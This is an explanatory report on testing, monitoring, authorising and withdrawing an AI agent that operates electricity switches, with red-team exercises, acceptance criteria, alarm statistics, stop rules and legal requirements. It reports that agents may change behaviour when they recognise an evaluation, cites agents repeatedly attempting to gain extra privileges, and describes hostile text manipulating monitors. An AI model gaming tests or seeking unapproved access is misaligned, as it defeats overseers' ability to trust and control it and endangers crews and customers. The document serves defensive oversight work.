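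Testing can also measure the skill of the team doing it. Suppose an engineer plants ten weaknesses in a copy of the system before the exercise, such as a tool that accepts commands from the wrong account. If the team finds only four of them, its failure to find any unplanted weaknesses is weak evidence that none exist. Even a team that finds all ten might miss subtler flaws, since engineers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of.

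ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend collecting many responses to the same prompt during evaluations to bring out the full range of an agent's behaviour. An attack may work only occasionally. If a message succeeds 2% of the time, a team that tries it once will almost certainly discard it, but it has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. The agencies also advise testing with different tools and degrees of autonomy.

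In the most useful exercise, the red team starts with the agent's credentials. The distributor already assumes in its hostile test that an attacker controls the agent, so the team should find out whether the surrounding controls stop it from operating a switch that is not on the list for the current fault, sending two commands within a minute or reaching the hospital's circuits. Engineers can read and repair those controls, so this exercise is more likely to produce a lasting improvement than another attempt to trick the model.

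ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get a good result, but give no measured rate. The distributor can make a test harder to recognise by copying the format, timing and untidiness of live messages. It should also compare the agent's results on the simulator with its later record on real faults. A large difference is a reason to stop, whether the agent recognised the test or the simulator was too easy.

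### From the simulator to live switches

CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic equipment outside live service, and using the live system only after the agent has done well enough there. The distributor can follow that order in four stages. It would test the narrower agent, which handles only the 300 irregular faults a year and sends about four commands for each.

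The distributor has records of about 1,800 irregular faults from the past six years. It can replay them to the agent in a simulation, sending the agent's commands to a model of the network. At 30 seconds a command, this takes 60 hours. The vendor must not have trained the agent on these records, or the test would measure its memory. CISA and its partners advise against exposing live data in test systems, so engineers should replace customers' names and addresses. They should also check that the simulator has no connection to the real network.

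**Hardware in the loop.** Engineers connect real controllers, switches and interlocks to the simulated network on a test bench. This can reveal problems that simulation alone may miss, such as a switch that sticks halfway, a command that arrives late or a connection that drops during a plan. The agencies note that virtual controllers can speed up the work where engineers don't need to model physical effects.

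In the next stage, the agent works alongside operators, receiving live fault reports and proposing plans, but it cannot send commands. The system records each plan before the engineer on duty makes her own decision, and a different engineer later judges the plan without knowing who wrote it. When the agent and the engineer on duty disagree, the agent is not necessarily wrong. If her first command differs from the agent's, the network changes in a way the agent did not plan for, so the judge has to run the rest of the agent's plan on the simulator. This stage should last a full year to cover every season.

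**Limited live use.** The agent operates switches in a few districts, and an engineer approves every plan. Fifty faults handled without harm would show only that the agent causes harm in fewer than one fault in 17, so this stage adds little statistical evidence. It is meant to expose unexpected problems while they can affect only a few customers. It also gives the agent real access to a critical asset, so the organisation has to accept the risk before the trial begins.

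Malik describes a similar progression at Microsoft. An agent first gives advice, then acts with approval, then acts with a review afterwards, and finally acts alone on approved types of incident. Promotion depends on the agent's success rate, speed and unnecessary actions, how often the system reverses its changes, and how often people overrule it. Malik does not publish the pass marks. The overrule rate needs careful interpretation, because it may fall once people stop reading the agent's requests. Microsoft's scheme also includes a level at which the agent refines its own procedures. The distributor should exclude that level, because each refinement would produce an untested system.

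### The acceptance criteria

The narrower agent may cause one harmful command to take effect each year. If the interlock stops 80 in 100, the agent may propose five a year, or one in every 60 faults, assuming that no fault produces more than one. The distributor's criteria might be:

| What the distributor tests | Measure | Pass mark | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's judgement | Faults with a harmful proposal, out of 1,800 on the simulator | At most 20 | The agent remains an adviser |
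| Judgement in storms | Faults with a harmful proposal, out of 600 storm faults | At most 4 | The agent may not act in storms |
| Interlock's rules | Harmful commands it allows, out of 100 | At most 13 | Engineers extend the rules and repeat the test |
| Agent's respect for repair tags | Faults in which it tries to close a switch onto a tagged line, out of 1,800 | At most 1 | The repair-tag interlock must be more reliable than 1 in 5,000 |
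| Repair-tag interlock | Closing commands it allows onto tagged lines, out of 15,000 | None | The agent may not close switches |
| Controls under attack | Forbidden commands that take effect while a red team holds the agent's credentials for 20 working days | None | No access until engineers fix the gap and a new team has tried |
| Approver, if the distributor wants to count one | Harmful plans approved, out of 100 that the interlock would allow | At most 4 | The approver does not count as a safeguard |
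| Agent's judgement on live faults | Faults with a harmful proposal, in a year of about 300 | At most 1 | The agent remains an adviser, and engineers check the simulator |
| Limited live use | Harmful commands that take effect, in 50 faults | None | The agent returns to advising while engineers investigate |

The pass marks, except those for the red-team exercise and limited live use, are set, as before, so that a system exactly at its limit would pass no more than about 5% of the time. For example, an agent that makes a harmful proposal in one of every 60 faults would make about 30 in 1,800 faults, and would rarely make 20 or fewer.

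The year of live faults is the hardest criterion to meet because the distributor cannot make more faults happen. An agent at the limit would make about five harmful proposals in that year. To have a 90% chance of making no more than one, an agent would need a harmful-proposal rate one-tenth of the limit. The distributor could relax this criterion by using the Bayesian formula to give the simulator results some weight, but only if the simulator has predicted the agent's live mistakes reasonably well.

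The 100 harmful commands for the interlock should resemble mistakes that agents actually make. A good agent will not produce enough of them, so engineers can run older or weaker models on the simulator and collect their errors. The approver's test should use only plans that the interlock would allow, so that it directly measures how much the approver adds to the interlock, even if the two share a weakness.

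If the developer releases a new model, the interlock's test results remain valid, but the distributor has to repeat the tests of the agent's judgement. Repeating them in the simulator takes only a few days, but building a new live record takes another year. A distributor that wants to rely on a live record therefore needs a contract that keeps the model unchanged during the trial and the period of use that follows. It may then miss improvements that make the model harder to deceive.

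## Monitoring the system and withdrawing access

An agent that passed every test in March may carry a different risk by November. By then the developer may have updated the model, an engineer may have connected a new tool, or the network itself may have changed. Monitoring lets the distributor check that the assumptions behind its approval still hold. It should also stop harm while there is time, which is much harder, because a wrongly opened switch cuts supply in under a second. (The distributor's figures are still illustrative.)

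Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release are not enough, because they take place in controlled conditions and the same model may respond differently to the same input. Their report for NIST draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society.

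The report offers no standard to follow, and participants complained that none exists. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The distributor therefore has to write its own plan, and should do so before the agent goes live.

### What to record, and where to keep it

If a breaker opens unexpectedly, an investigator will want to know what the agent had read, what it tried to do, which permissions it held and how the safeguards responded. The distributor should therefore record:

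- every text the agent reads, including replies from its tools
- every tool call, with its values and the time
- the model version and instructions in force
- every change to the agent's permissions
- every approval, with the screen the approver saw
- every command that the interlock blocked or the approver refused

ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend recording the agent's written reasoning and flagging any mismatch between what it says it will do and what it does. The reasoning is a useful clue for an investigator, but it may not show the real cause of the action.

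The distributor needs to record every command the agent proposes, including blocked commands that had no effect, to notice if the agent's judgement is getting worse. Suppose the agent proposes ten dangerous commands a year and the interlock stops 99 in 100. A log of proposals would contain all ten each year, while a log of completed commands would contain, on average, one every ten years.

The agent must be unable to write to any of these records, because an attacker who controlled it would probably tamper with the log first. The switching system and the account system should each write their own records and send them to a store that accepts new entries but no edits. The agent's transcript can be kept with them as additional evidence. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

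The difficulty with agents' logs is finding the few entries that matter. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, although the agencies warn that the logs can grow very large. If each action generates a megabyte of logs, roughly the text of a long novel, 20,000 actions a year fill only 20 gigabytes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitoring program scores each command the agent proposes and raises an alarm if the command looks harmful. With a careful approver and an interlock in place, the agent as requested could propose about ten commands a year that would cause a major outage, or 5 in every 10,000 actions. The monitor flags 95% of these commands and 1% of the harmless ones.

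| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in a year | 10 | 19,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 19,790 |

Of about 210 alarms, fewer than 10 are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless commands outnumber harmful ones by 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless commands produces far more false alarms than real ones. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

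At half an hour per alarm, engineers would spend 105 hours a year, or 14 working days, on alarms. The distributor can spare that time, although it amounts to 11 hours for each harmful command found. The effect on engineers' attention is more serious. They would get about four alarms a week and might go more than a month between real ones, so they would learn to expect false alarms. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

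False alarms also delay repairs if the agent has to wait for the engineer. About 1,200 of its commands each year deal with irregular faults, and the monitor would wrongly flag 12 of them. A half-hour delay for 2,000 customers is 1,000 customer-hours, so the 12 false alarms would add up to 12,000 customer-hours a year. That is 12% of what the agent saves each year by acting instead of only advising.

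When the agent proposes fewer harmful commands, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If it proposed only one harmful command a year, about one alarm in 210 would be real. The distributor should therefore test the monitor on recorded harmful commands, with the test disconnected from the switches, and count how many it flags, rather than judge it by how often its alarms are right.

A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful commands. If it flagged 0.1% of harmless commands and 70% of harmful ones, it would raise 20 false alarms and seven real ones a year, and miss three harmful commands. Keeping the original sensitivity and adding a second check may work better. Suppose a conventional program simulates each flagged command on the current network and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About nine real alarms and ten false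 ones would remain each year. As with the approver and the interlock, this works only if the two checks fail in different cases.

Some alarms produce few false alerts because no legitimate task would trigger them. An engineer can leave a *canary*, such as a fake password, somewhere the agent has no reason to look. If anything uses the password, the agent or someone directing it has probably strayed outside the authorized task. A canary will not detect a mistaken switching command that the agent is permitted to issue.

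### How fast the response has to be

In the hostile test, the distributor assumed that engineers would need ten minutes to stop a rogue agent. The alarm might take one minute, an engineer might then need six to understand it and decide what to do, and cutting the connection might take three. If the alarm cut the connection automatically, the agent as requested could send 60 commands instead of 600, and the narrower agent could send one instead of ten.

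CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can grow before operators notice. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

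Even an automatic stop is too late if a single command does the damage, so the interlock is still needed to protect a repair crew. The distributor should count the monitor as a safeguard only against harm that takes longer to happen than the stop takes to work, such as harm from a series of commands or from a cable that overheats over several minutes.

A person can respond in time to slower problems, such as an altered breaker setting or agent plans that gradually get worse. An automatic stop for these would add false stops without preventing much harm.

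The ten minutes are also an assumption until someone has timed them. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises in which its own specialists attacked critical infrastructure organisations at their request. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at one organisation the attackers took over several workstations and gained further privileges, and the security team never flagged them. The other organisation caught and isolated the first intrusion. Two volunteer organisations are too few to give a detection rate, and the attackers were people rather than AI agents, but the distributor can't assume that it would catch an intrusion as the second organisation did.

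A drill can fail even when the alarm works. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst spots the intrusion but does not know who can approve disabling the account, and recommends recording how long such decisions take. At the distributor, the engineer on duty should be able to stop the agent at any hour without asking anyone.

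The stop should also take effect in the systems the agent uses. Shutting down the server that runs the agent may not be enough, because the agent can also work through other tools and services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains. The switching system should refuse the agent's commands and cancel any in the queue, and the account system should revoke the agent's credentials.

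### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the agent has moved 2,000 customers to a neighbouring cable that can carry the extra load for only 20 minutes, and is about to move some of them to a third circuit. If the distributor stops the agent now and does nothing else, the cable will overheat and its breaker will trip, cutting power to the 2,000 customers and to those already on the cable.

The distributor can avoid this by accepting only switching plans that are safe to abandon after any step. If no such plan exists, a conventional program should be ready to finish the work or return the network to its last safe state. CISA and its partners say more generally that an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations.

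Stopping the agent can do harm even when the network is in a safe state. In the storm considered earlier, with 40 irregular faults, engineers working alone would take 55 minutes longer per fault than the agent. Customers would lose about 73,000 customer-hours as a result, six times the 12,000 lost in the narrower agent's worst hostile episode. The loss could be higher, because the engineers might not keep up with 40 faults. If the agent continued to advise them, the delay would fall to ten minutes per fault and the loss to about 13,000 customer-hours.

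The response should depend on what went wrong. If the monitor breaks down, the agent can go back to only giving advice while engineers repair the monitor. If someone else appears to be directing the agent, they may be controlling its advice too. The distributor should then disconnect the agent completely, despite the cost, because an attacker left in control could cause harm repeatedly.

An attacker who learns which messages trigger the stop could send them during a storm to deprive the distributor of its agent. The distributor should therefore be able to check a suspected false alarm and restore the agent within minutes.

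Saul (2026), whose team at Amazon Web Services helps customers respond to security incidents, advises organisations to write down before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. Both questions are much harder to answer during an incident.

### Keeping manual control possible

The distributor can withdraw the agent only if something else can do its work. The fixed program can handle ordinary faults, as long as engineers still maintain it. Irregular faults go back to the control engineers, who may be out of practice after a year without handling one. CISA and its partners advise that operators' emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

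Suppose 30 engineers used to handle the 300 irregular faults, ten each a year. To keep them in practice, the distributor could reserve one fault in ten for them. Each engineer would get only one fault a year, and customers would lose an extra 55,000 customer-hours, more than half of the agent's annual benefit. Practice on the simulator does not affect customers, so most of it should happen there. A few live exercises without the agent, in calm weather, would show whether skills practised on the simulator carry over to live operation.

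These exercises also test the approval's assumption that engineers alone restore supply in 60 minutes. If their average has risen to 90 minutes, withdrawing the agent will lengthen outages more than planned, and the distributor may hesitate to do it. Cutting control-room staff because the agent is working well would make this problem worse. The distributor should keep enough engineers to run the network without the agent, and subtract their salaries from the savings it expects.

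### Changes that void the earlier evidence

A new model version needs new tests of its judgement, so the distributor has to know when the version changes. A model on the developer's servers can change without any visible sign. The distributor can require notice in the contract, and can also give the agent the same 200 recorded faults every night and compare its answers with earlier ones. If the distributor has arranged for the same input to produce the same output, any difference means that the model or its set-up has changed.

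A new tool may change the risk even if the model stays the same. A connection to the work-order system, for example, may let the agent do things that nobody tested. Engineers should repeat the hostile test and the tests of the agent's judgement with the tool connected.

Giving the agent a wider task also means using it for work that the existing evidence doesn't cover. Its results on irregular faults are little guide to how it would handle planned maintenance, where the sequences are longer and crews are more often working on the line.

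The agent's performance can worsen without any of these changes. CISA and its partners describe *drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate because it receives data unlike its training data. For example, suppose faults involving home batteries made up 5% of the distributor's test cases, and the agent made a harmful proposal in one in 30 of them, compared with one in 300 other faults. If batteries spread until they are involved in 20% of faults, the agent's overall rate of harmful proposals nearly doubles, from one in 207 faults to one in 107.

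The distributor can catch this early by comparing the mix of live faults with the mix in its tests. Only 90 of the 1,800 recorded faults involved batteries, so even no failures in all 90 would show only that the failure rate for such faults was below one in 30. Once these faults become common, the distributor needs more test cases that include them.

### How permissions grow between reviews

Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a security company, uses the term *authority drift* for permissions that expand beyond what an organisation approved. He says this can happen when an agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, when a developer connects the agent to a new tool to solve an immediate problem, or when someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up and never revisits it.

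An engineer at the distributor might connect the agent to the work-order system so that it can see where repair crews are, which looks like a safety improvement. But the account he uses can also mark jobs as finished, which removes their repair tags. The change therefore gives the agent a power that the distributor expressly refused it.

A review every three months would leave such a permission in place for about 45 days on average. A program that compares the agent's permissions with the approved list every night would find it within a day and could remove it automatically. The list has to include what the agent can do through other systems, or the comparison would miss the repair tags. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend checking the register of approved agents against the agents actually running.

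Reliance on the agent can grow in the same way. Another program might start using the agent's fault diagnoses to schedule crews, and an error that once delayed a repair could then send them to the wrong street. CISA and its partners advise operators to list both the AI system and the components that depend on it.

Many organisations would struggle to make these comparisons. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 US federal technology leaders, 24% reported high or complete visibility of the channel through which agents act. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, by Gary Barlet of Illumio, cites a US defence agency's bulletin in which 44% of organisations had minimal or no visibility of agents' activity. Netskope and Illumio both sell remedies for this problem, and neither figure shows how often permissions have grown.

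An agent with switching rights resembles an *insider*, a person with legitimate access who could do damage. CISA updated its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The guide covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive staff, but not AI agents as insiders. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who consider agents the more urgent problem, though some of them sell products to address it.

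Parts of the guide still apply when the insider is an AI agent. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026) lists the features of a good programme, including identifying critical assets and tracking access to them. Another feature, working with troubled individuals before they do harm, has no equivalent for an agent. The advice on deception applies directly to the approver, who might get a call in a forged voice asking her to approve a plan quickly.

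### Rules for withdrawing access

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for going back to systems without AI. The distributor should set these thresholds before the agent goes live, because staff who later come to depend on it, such as a control-room manager, can explain away each bad month as an exception.

At the accepted rate of ten harmful proposals a year, an average month has 0.83. If they occur independently, the chance of *k* in a month follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events:

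P(*k*) = e^(−0.83) × 0.83ᵏ / *k*!

Adding the probabilities for zero, one, two and three gives 99%, so an agent at the accepted rate would produce four or more in a month only about 1% of the time. The distributor can therefore suspend access when the count reaches four. The count should include proposals that the interlock or the approver stopped. It should also cover every 1,700 actions instead of each calendar month, because a busy month could otherwise trigger a suspension just by having more actions.

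The rule would still suspend an agent that has not got worse about once in eight years, which is tolerable. It is weaker at catching moderate deterioration. If the true rate of harmful proposals tripled, the rule would trigger in only about one month in four, and if the rate doubled, in one month in 11. A yearly count helps detect such changes, because an agent would make 18 or more harmful proposals in 1.4% of years at the accepted rate, but in 70% of years if the rate had doubled.

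Each limit needs its own count. The narrower agent may make only five harmful proposals a year, and an agent at that limit has about a 1% chance of making three in a given month. If an agent stayed well below its limit in testing, the distributor should also investigate when its rate rises above the tested rate. An agent that averaged one harmful proposal a year in testing would, at that rate, make two in the same month about once in 25 years.

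Counting takes too long for some events, and it does not suit attacks at all. The distributor's rules might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Four harmful proposals in 1,700 actions, or 18 in a year | The agent returns to advising until it passes its tests again |
| One major outage caused by the agent | The agent loses control of all switches until engineers have investigated |
| Use of a canary, or any attempt to reach the logs or change its own permissions | The distributor disconnects the agent and revokes its credentials |
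| The monitor or the log stops working | The agent returns to advising until it works again |
| An unapproved change to the model, its instructions or its tools | The agent returns to advising until engineers have repeated the tests |
| The interlock allows a command that its rules forbid | The agent may not switch until engineers have repaired and retested the interlock |

One major outage is enough to withdraw access because an agent at its risk limit would have only a 1% chance of causing one in any given year. The rule on permissions may be burdensome. Over eight months, Microsoft's system blocked 47 attempts to gain extra privileges across more than 20 agents. If those attempts were evenly spread, each agent would trigger the rule every three or four months. The distributor would then do better to find out why the agent keeps trying than to drop the rule.

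### Investigating and restarting

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 give the fullest official account of what to do after an AI agent is stopped. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten. Operators should preserve the model, the environment it ran in and its logs, pause similar agents, and look for anything the agent left behind, such as a backdoor. Any AI used to help analyse the incident should come from a different model family. Operators should also treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, since a monitor built on a language model can also be manipulated by hostile text.

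Before restarting the system, operators should check that monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The distributor could run the agent's recorded commands on the simulator with the new rules in place. Engineers should also vary the details of the incident, because a rule written for one incident may miss similar ones.

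The practices do not fully suit the distributor, because the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The agencies' definition of a control incident also excludes anything an attacker directed. That distinction is useful in a later report, but nobody knows the cause in the first few minutes, so the agent's behaviour should trigger the distributor's stop, whatever the cause.

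A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the organisations that agents have harmed. By his count, about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed by AI companies reached an outsider, and none of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act.

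His criticism is fair about what victims should do for themselves, but it goes too far if it suggests that the agencies forgot them. Under the eighth practice, operators should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. But victims have to wait for this notice, and companies have taken months to send it. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so a warning after 84 days, as in the Australian case, leaves them six days to save the evidence.

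The distributor's agent might disrupt a hospital or a neighbouring network, and somebody else's agent might break into the distributor's systems. The distributor should keep its logs for at least two years, which costs very little at 20 gigabytes a year, and require its vendor to report within days any incident involving the same model. It should also agree with the hospital beforehand whom to call, because the hospital may need to start its generators before anyone knows why the supply failed.

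NIST plans further guidance. According to MeriTalk, the report of its May workshop proposes updating the agency's general advice on incident response and possibly its advice on managing logs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that later work on the October practices may address agentic AI. A distributor that grants access before the new guidance appears should review its withdrawal rules when it does, but should not loosen them while the agent is suspended.

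## Who accepts the risk, and what the decision must record

Once the test results are in, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and answer for it if the agent blacks out a town. If nobody has that job, the decision tends to happen by default. A trial goes well, the manager extends it, and a year later the agent has access that no one remembers granting. US federal agencies guard against this by requiring a signature. (The distributor's figures and test results are illustrative.)

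### How a US agency authorises a system

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (second revision, December 2018), a system's owner assembles a package before the agency switches the system on. The package contains the security plan, the assessors' report, a schedule for fixing known defects and a summary. The owner may attach a rebuttal to the assessors' report but may not change their findings.

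The package goes to the authorising official, a senior manager with the power to take responsibility for the system. A representative may do all the preparatory work, but only the official can accept the risk and sign. If a defect will not be fixed, the official has to accept it explicitly as residual risk. The framework gives no figure for acceptable residual risk, so each organisation needs its own limit before the package arrives.

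The official can authorise the system to operate or refuse. A refusal keeps a new system out of service and halts one already running. For a system that another organisation runs, such as a cloud service, the official issues an *authorisation to use*, which draws on the provider's authorisation package. A distributor whose agent depends on a model hosted on the developer's servers is in a similar position. It can ask the provider for more information or stronger controls, and add its own controls if the provider declines, but NIST holds the customer responsible for the risk either way.

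An authorisation states its conditions, its expiry date and any events that require an early review, such as a new threat, a significant change to the system or its suppliers, or a breach of the organisation's risk threshold. The official can rescind the authorisation if the owner breaks the conditions, for example by letting the monitoring lapse. A change of official also triggers a review, and the successor has to read the package and accept the risk personally. If the successor only sets new conditions, the old expiry date still applies.

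Agencies may drop the expiry date under *ongoing authorisation*, in which monitoring gives the official enough information to keep reconsidering the decision. This requires a complete initial review and a reliable monitoring programme. The distributor's monitor has never run in live service, so the agent's authorisation should have an expiry date. The agent will then lose its access if everyone forgets the review.

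### Why the control-room manager should not sign

The manager who asked for the agent knows the work best, and NIST's framework does not clearly bar her from accepting the risk. It directs organisations to prevent conflicts of interest when one person holds several roles, but it also allows the head of a business operation to serve as authorising official. This makes some sense, because an official with no responsibility for outages would lose nothing by refusing every request, while customers waited longer for power to be restored.

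The manager has the opposite problem, because her results depend on fast repairs. She would get credit for every quick restoration, and a rare disaster would probably happen after she had moved on. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing a major outage each year, a manager who stays for three years has a 97% chance of seeing only the benefits.

The signatory should be someone responsible for both outage length and the safety of the public and the repair crews. At the distributor, this is the director of network operations, to whom the manager and the head of safety both report. He should also consult whoever tracks risk across the company, since this agent may use only its share of the combined limit. NIST notes that authorising officials can have "narrow or localized perspectives" and requires a similar consultation.

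The people who test the agent should report to the head of safety. Under NIST's framework, the authorising official decides how independent the assessors must be, within the requirements of law and policy. A director who wants a favourable answer could therefore choose friendly assessors, so the distributor should set the reporting line before testing starts.

### An assurance case for the agent

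The director cannot check 1,800 simulated faults himself, but he can examine the reasoning in an *assurance case*, which sets out a claim about the system, the argument for it, and the evidence for each step of the argument. It should also record the remaining doubts. A folder of test reports may hold the same evidence, but the reader would have to work out which result supports which conclusion.

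Here the claim is that the narrower agent, which handles irregular faults one at a time, will stay within the distributor's limits for a year. A first draft might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one harmful command a year takes effect | The agent proposes at most five, and the interlock stops at least 80 in 100 | Harmful proposals in 12 of 1,800 simulated faults and 1 of 300 live ones; the interlock allowed 9 of 100 harmful commands | The simulator may leave out something important |
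| The agent kills a crew member less than once in 5,000 years | The repair-tag interlock blocks any command to close a switch onto a tagged line | No failures in 15,000 attempts | None |
| An attacker who controls the agent can do only tolerable harm | Devices outside the agent confine it to the switches around the fault and one command a minute | A red team held the agent's credentials for 20 working days, and no forbidden command took effect | A better team might succeed |

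Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants it to succeed, so the director should give the draft to a reviewer whose task is to find its flaws. The second row is a good place to start, because it is the weakest part of the case even though it has the most impressive evidence and no recorded doubt.

The test shows that the interlock reads tags correctly, but the claim is about protecting people. If a crew forgets to place its tag, the interlock cannot protect them, and the agent gets no warning either, because it reads the same tags when it plans.

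Suppose that, ten times a year, a crew is working on a line that the agent would make live if it saw no tag. Supervisors have visited 9,200 jobs and found four without a tag, so the distributor can be 95% confident that crews forget the tag on fewer than one job in 1,000. At that rate, the agent could send current to a crew once in a century. If each such accident killed one person, the risk would be 50 times the limit, and further testing of the interlock would not reveal this risk.

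The distributor needs a check that does not depend on the tags. Before approving a plan, the engineer on duty can take the dispatch list, telephone every crew working nearby and confirm that each is clear of the line. Suppose the distributor runs 200 drills with an untagged crew on the list and the calls find the crew every time. By the rule of three, the calls miss fewer than one crew in 67:

0.01 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.00015

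That is one death in about 6,700 years, which is within the limit. The revised case should record the remaining doubt that a crew might also be missing from the dispatch list, and name the person who will investigate it.

In the test of her judgement, the approving engineer let through 11 of 100 harmful plans, when the pass mark allowed no more than four. The distributor therefore gives her no credit for spotting bad plans, although she will catch many of them. It counts only the telephone calls, because the crews' answers do not come from the agent, the tags or the network diagram.

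### What the law requires

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk those AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the Act does not classify every AI system in a listed sector as high-risk. A program that drafts maintenance schedules probably falls outside the category. A switching agent is harder to classify, because its failure can kill someone but its main purpose is to restore supply. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission had only draft guidelines on classification in July 2026, so a distributor in the EU should plan as though its switching agent is high-risk.

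Article 9 applies to the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must reduce risk until the residual risk, both for each hazard and overall, can be judged acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must suspend use if the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. A distributor that adapts a general-purpose AI system to operate switches may become a provider and take on the Article 9 duties too.

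These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The delay may not help the distributor much, because if the agent's year of working alongside operators starts in January 2027, the director cannot sign before January 2028, a month after the duties begin. Systems already on the market have a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The grace period ends when a system's design changes significantly, and replacing the model might count as such a change.

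In North America, the binding rules on access are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. One standard, CIP-004, covers background checks and training for people who get electronic access to important grid systems. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who writes a blog on these standards, says they contain nothing for or against AI because nearly all of them predate generative AI. He opposes rewriting CIP-004 to let AI agents hold access as if they were vetted staff. He does not object to AI that advises an authorised person, since the standards apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes.

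Alrich writes that the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent will not cut a line by mistake. This is again a demand for proof, which control engineers could not meet either. His stronger argument is that a supplier can block a particular mistake by a language model but cannot trace its cause and guarantee that the mistake will not return in a slightly different form. This supports his conclusion that agents should never have control, and it also supports keeping the safeguards outside the model.

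NERC's standards changed in 2026, but the changes were not about AI. A revised standard on security management took effect in April (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter*, 2026), and one on communications between control centres followed in July (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter*, 2026). According to a roadmap attributed to NERC (2026), most of the operational technology behind the grid now lies outside the two stricter tiers of the CIP standards. Local distribution networks are largely outside the standards altogether. No binding electricity rule from 2026 appears to have been written specifically for AI agents.

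| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 26 | Acceptable residual risk, trained oversight, monitoring and logs | Binding from 2 December 2027 if the agent is high-risk |
| NERC's CIP standards | Vetted, trained people for access to important grid systems | Binding now on the North American high-voltage grid |
| Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act | Risks to staff and public as low as reasonably practicable | Binding now in Great Britain, whatever the technology |
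| NIST's risk management framework | A named official who accepts the risk | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for companies |
| CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology | Limits on active control by AI without a human in the loop | Advice |
| The six agencies' guidance on agents | Low-risk tasks only | Advice |

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but after a fatal accident a court or regulator may ask why the distributor ignored published advice from several governments. A reason written down before the accident will be more convincing than one given afterwards.

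### Whether a company may accept risk for the public

When the director signs, he accepts a risk that falls mainly on other people. NIST requires an authorising official to weigh the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, but its authorisation process includes no step for getting their agreement. The EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights, but exempts critical infrastructure from this duty. Customers cannot avoid the risk by switching supplier, because only one company's cables reach each home. Requiring consent from all 400,000 of them would not work, because a single refusal could block a change that benefits everyone else.

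The decision is easier to defend because most of the people at risk also benefit. When the agent moves customers from a damaged circuit to a neighbouring one, the neighbours run a small risk of losing power so that others can get theirs back. Over a few decades, most streets will have both taken this risk and benefited from it. This reasoning fails for people who would lose far more than average, such as a customer on a ventilator or the hospital's patients. It also fails for the repair crews, who risk death and gain little from a faster restoration. The distributor owes these groups separate protection, and cannot justify the risk to them by the average benefit.

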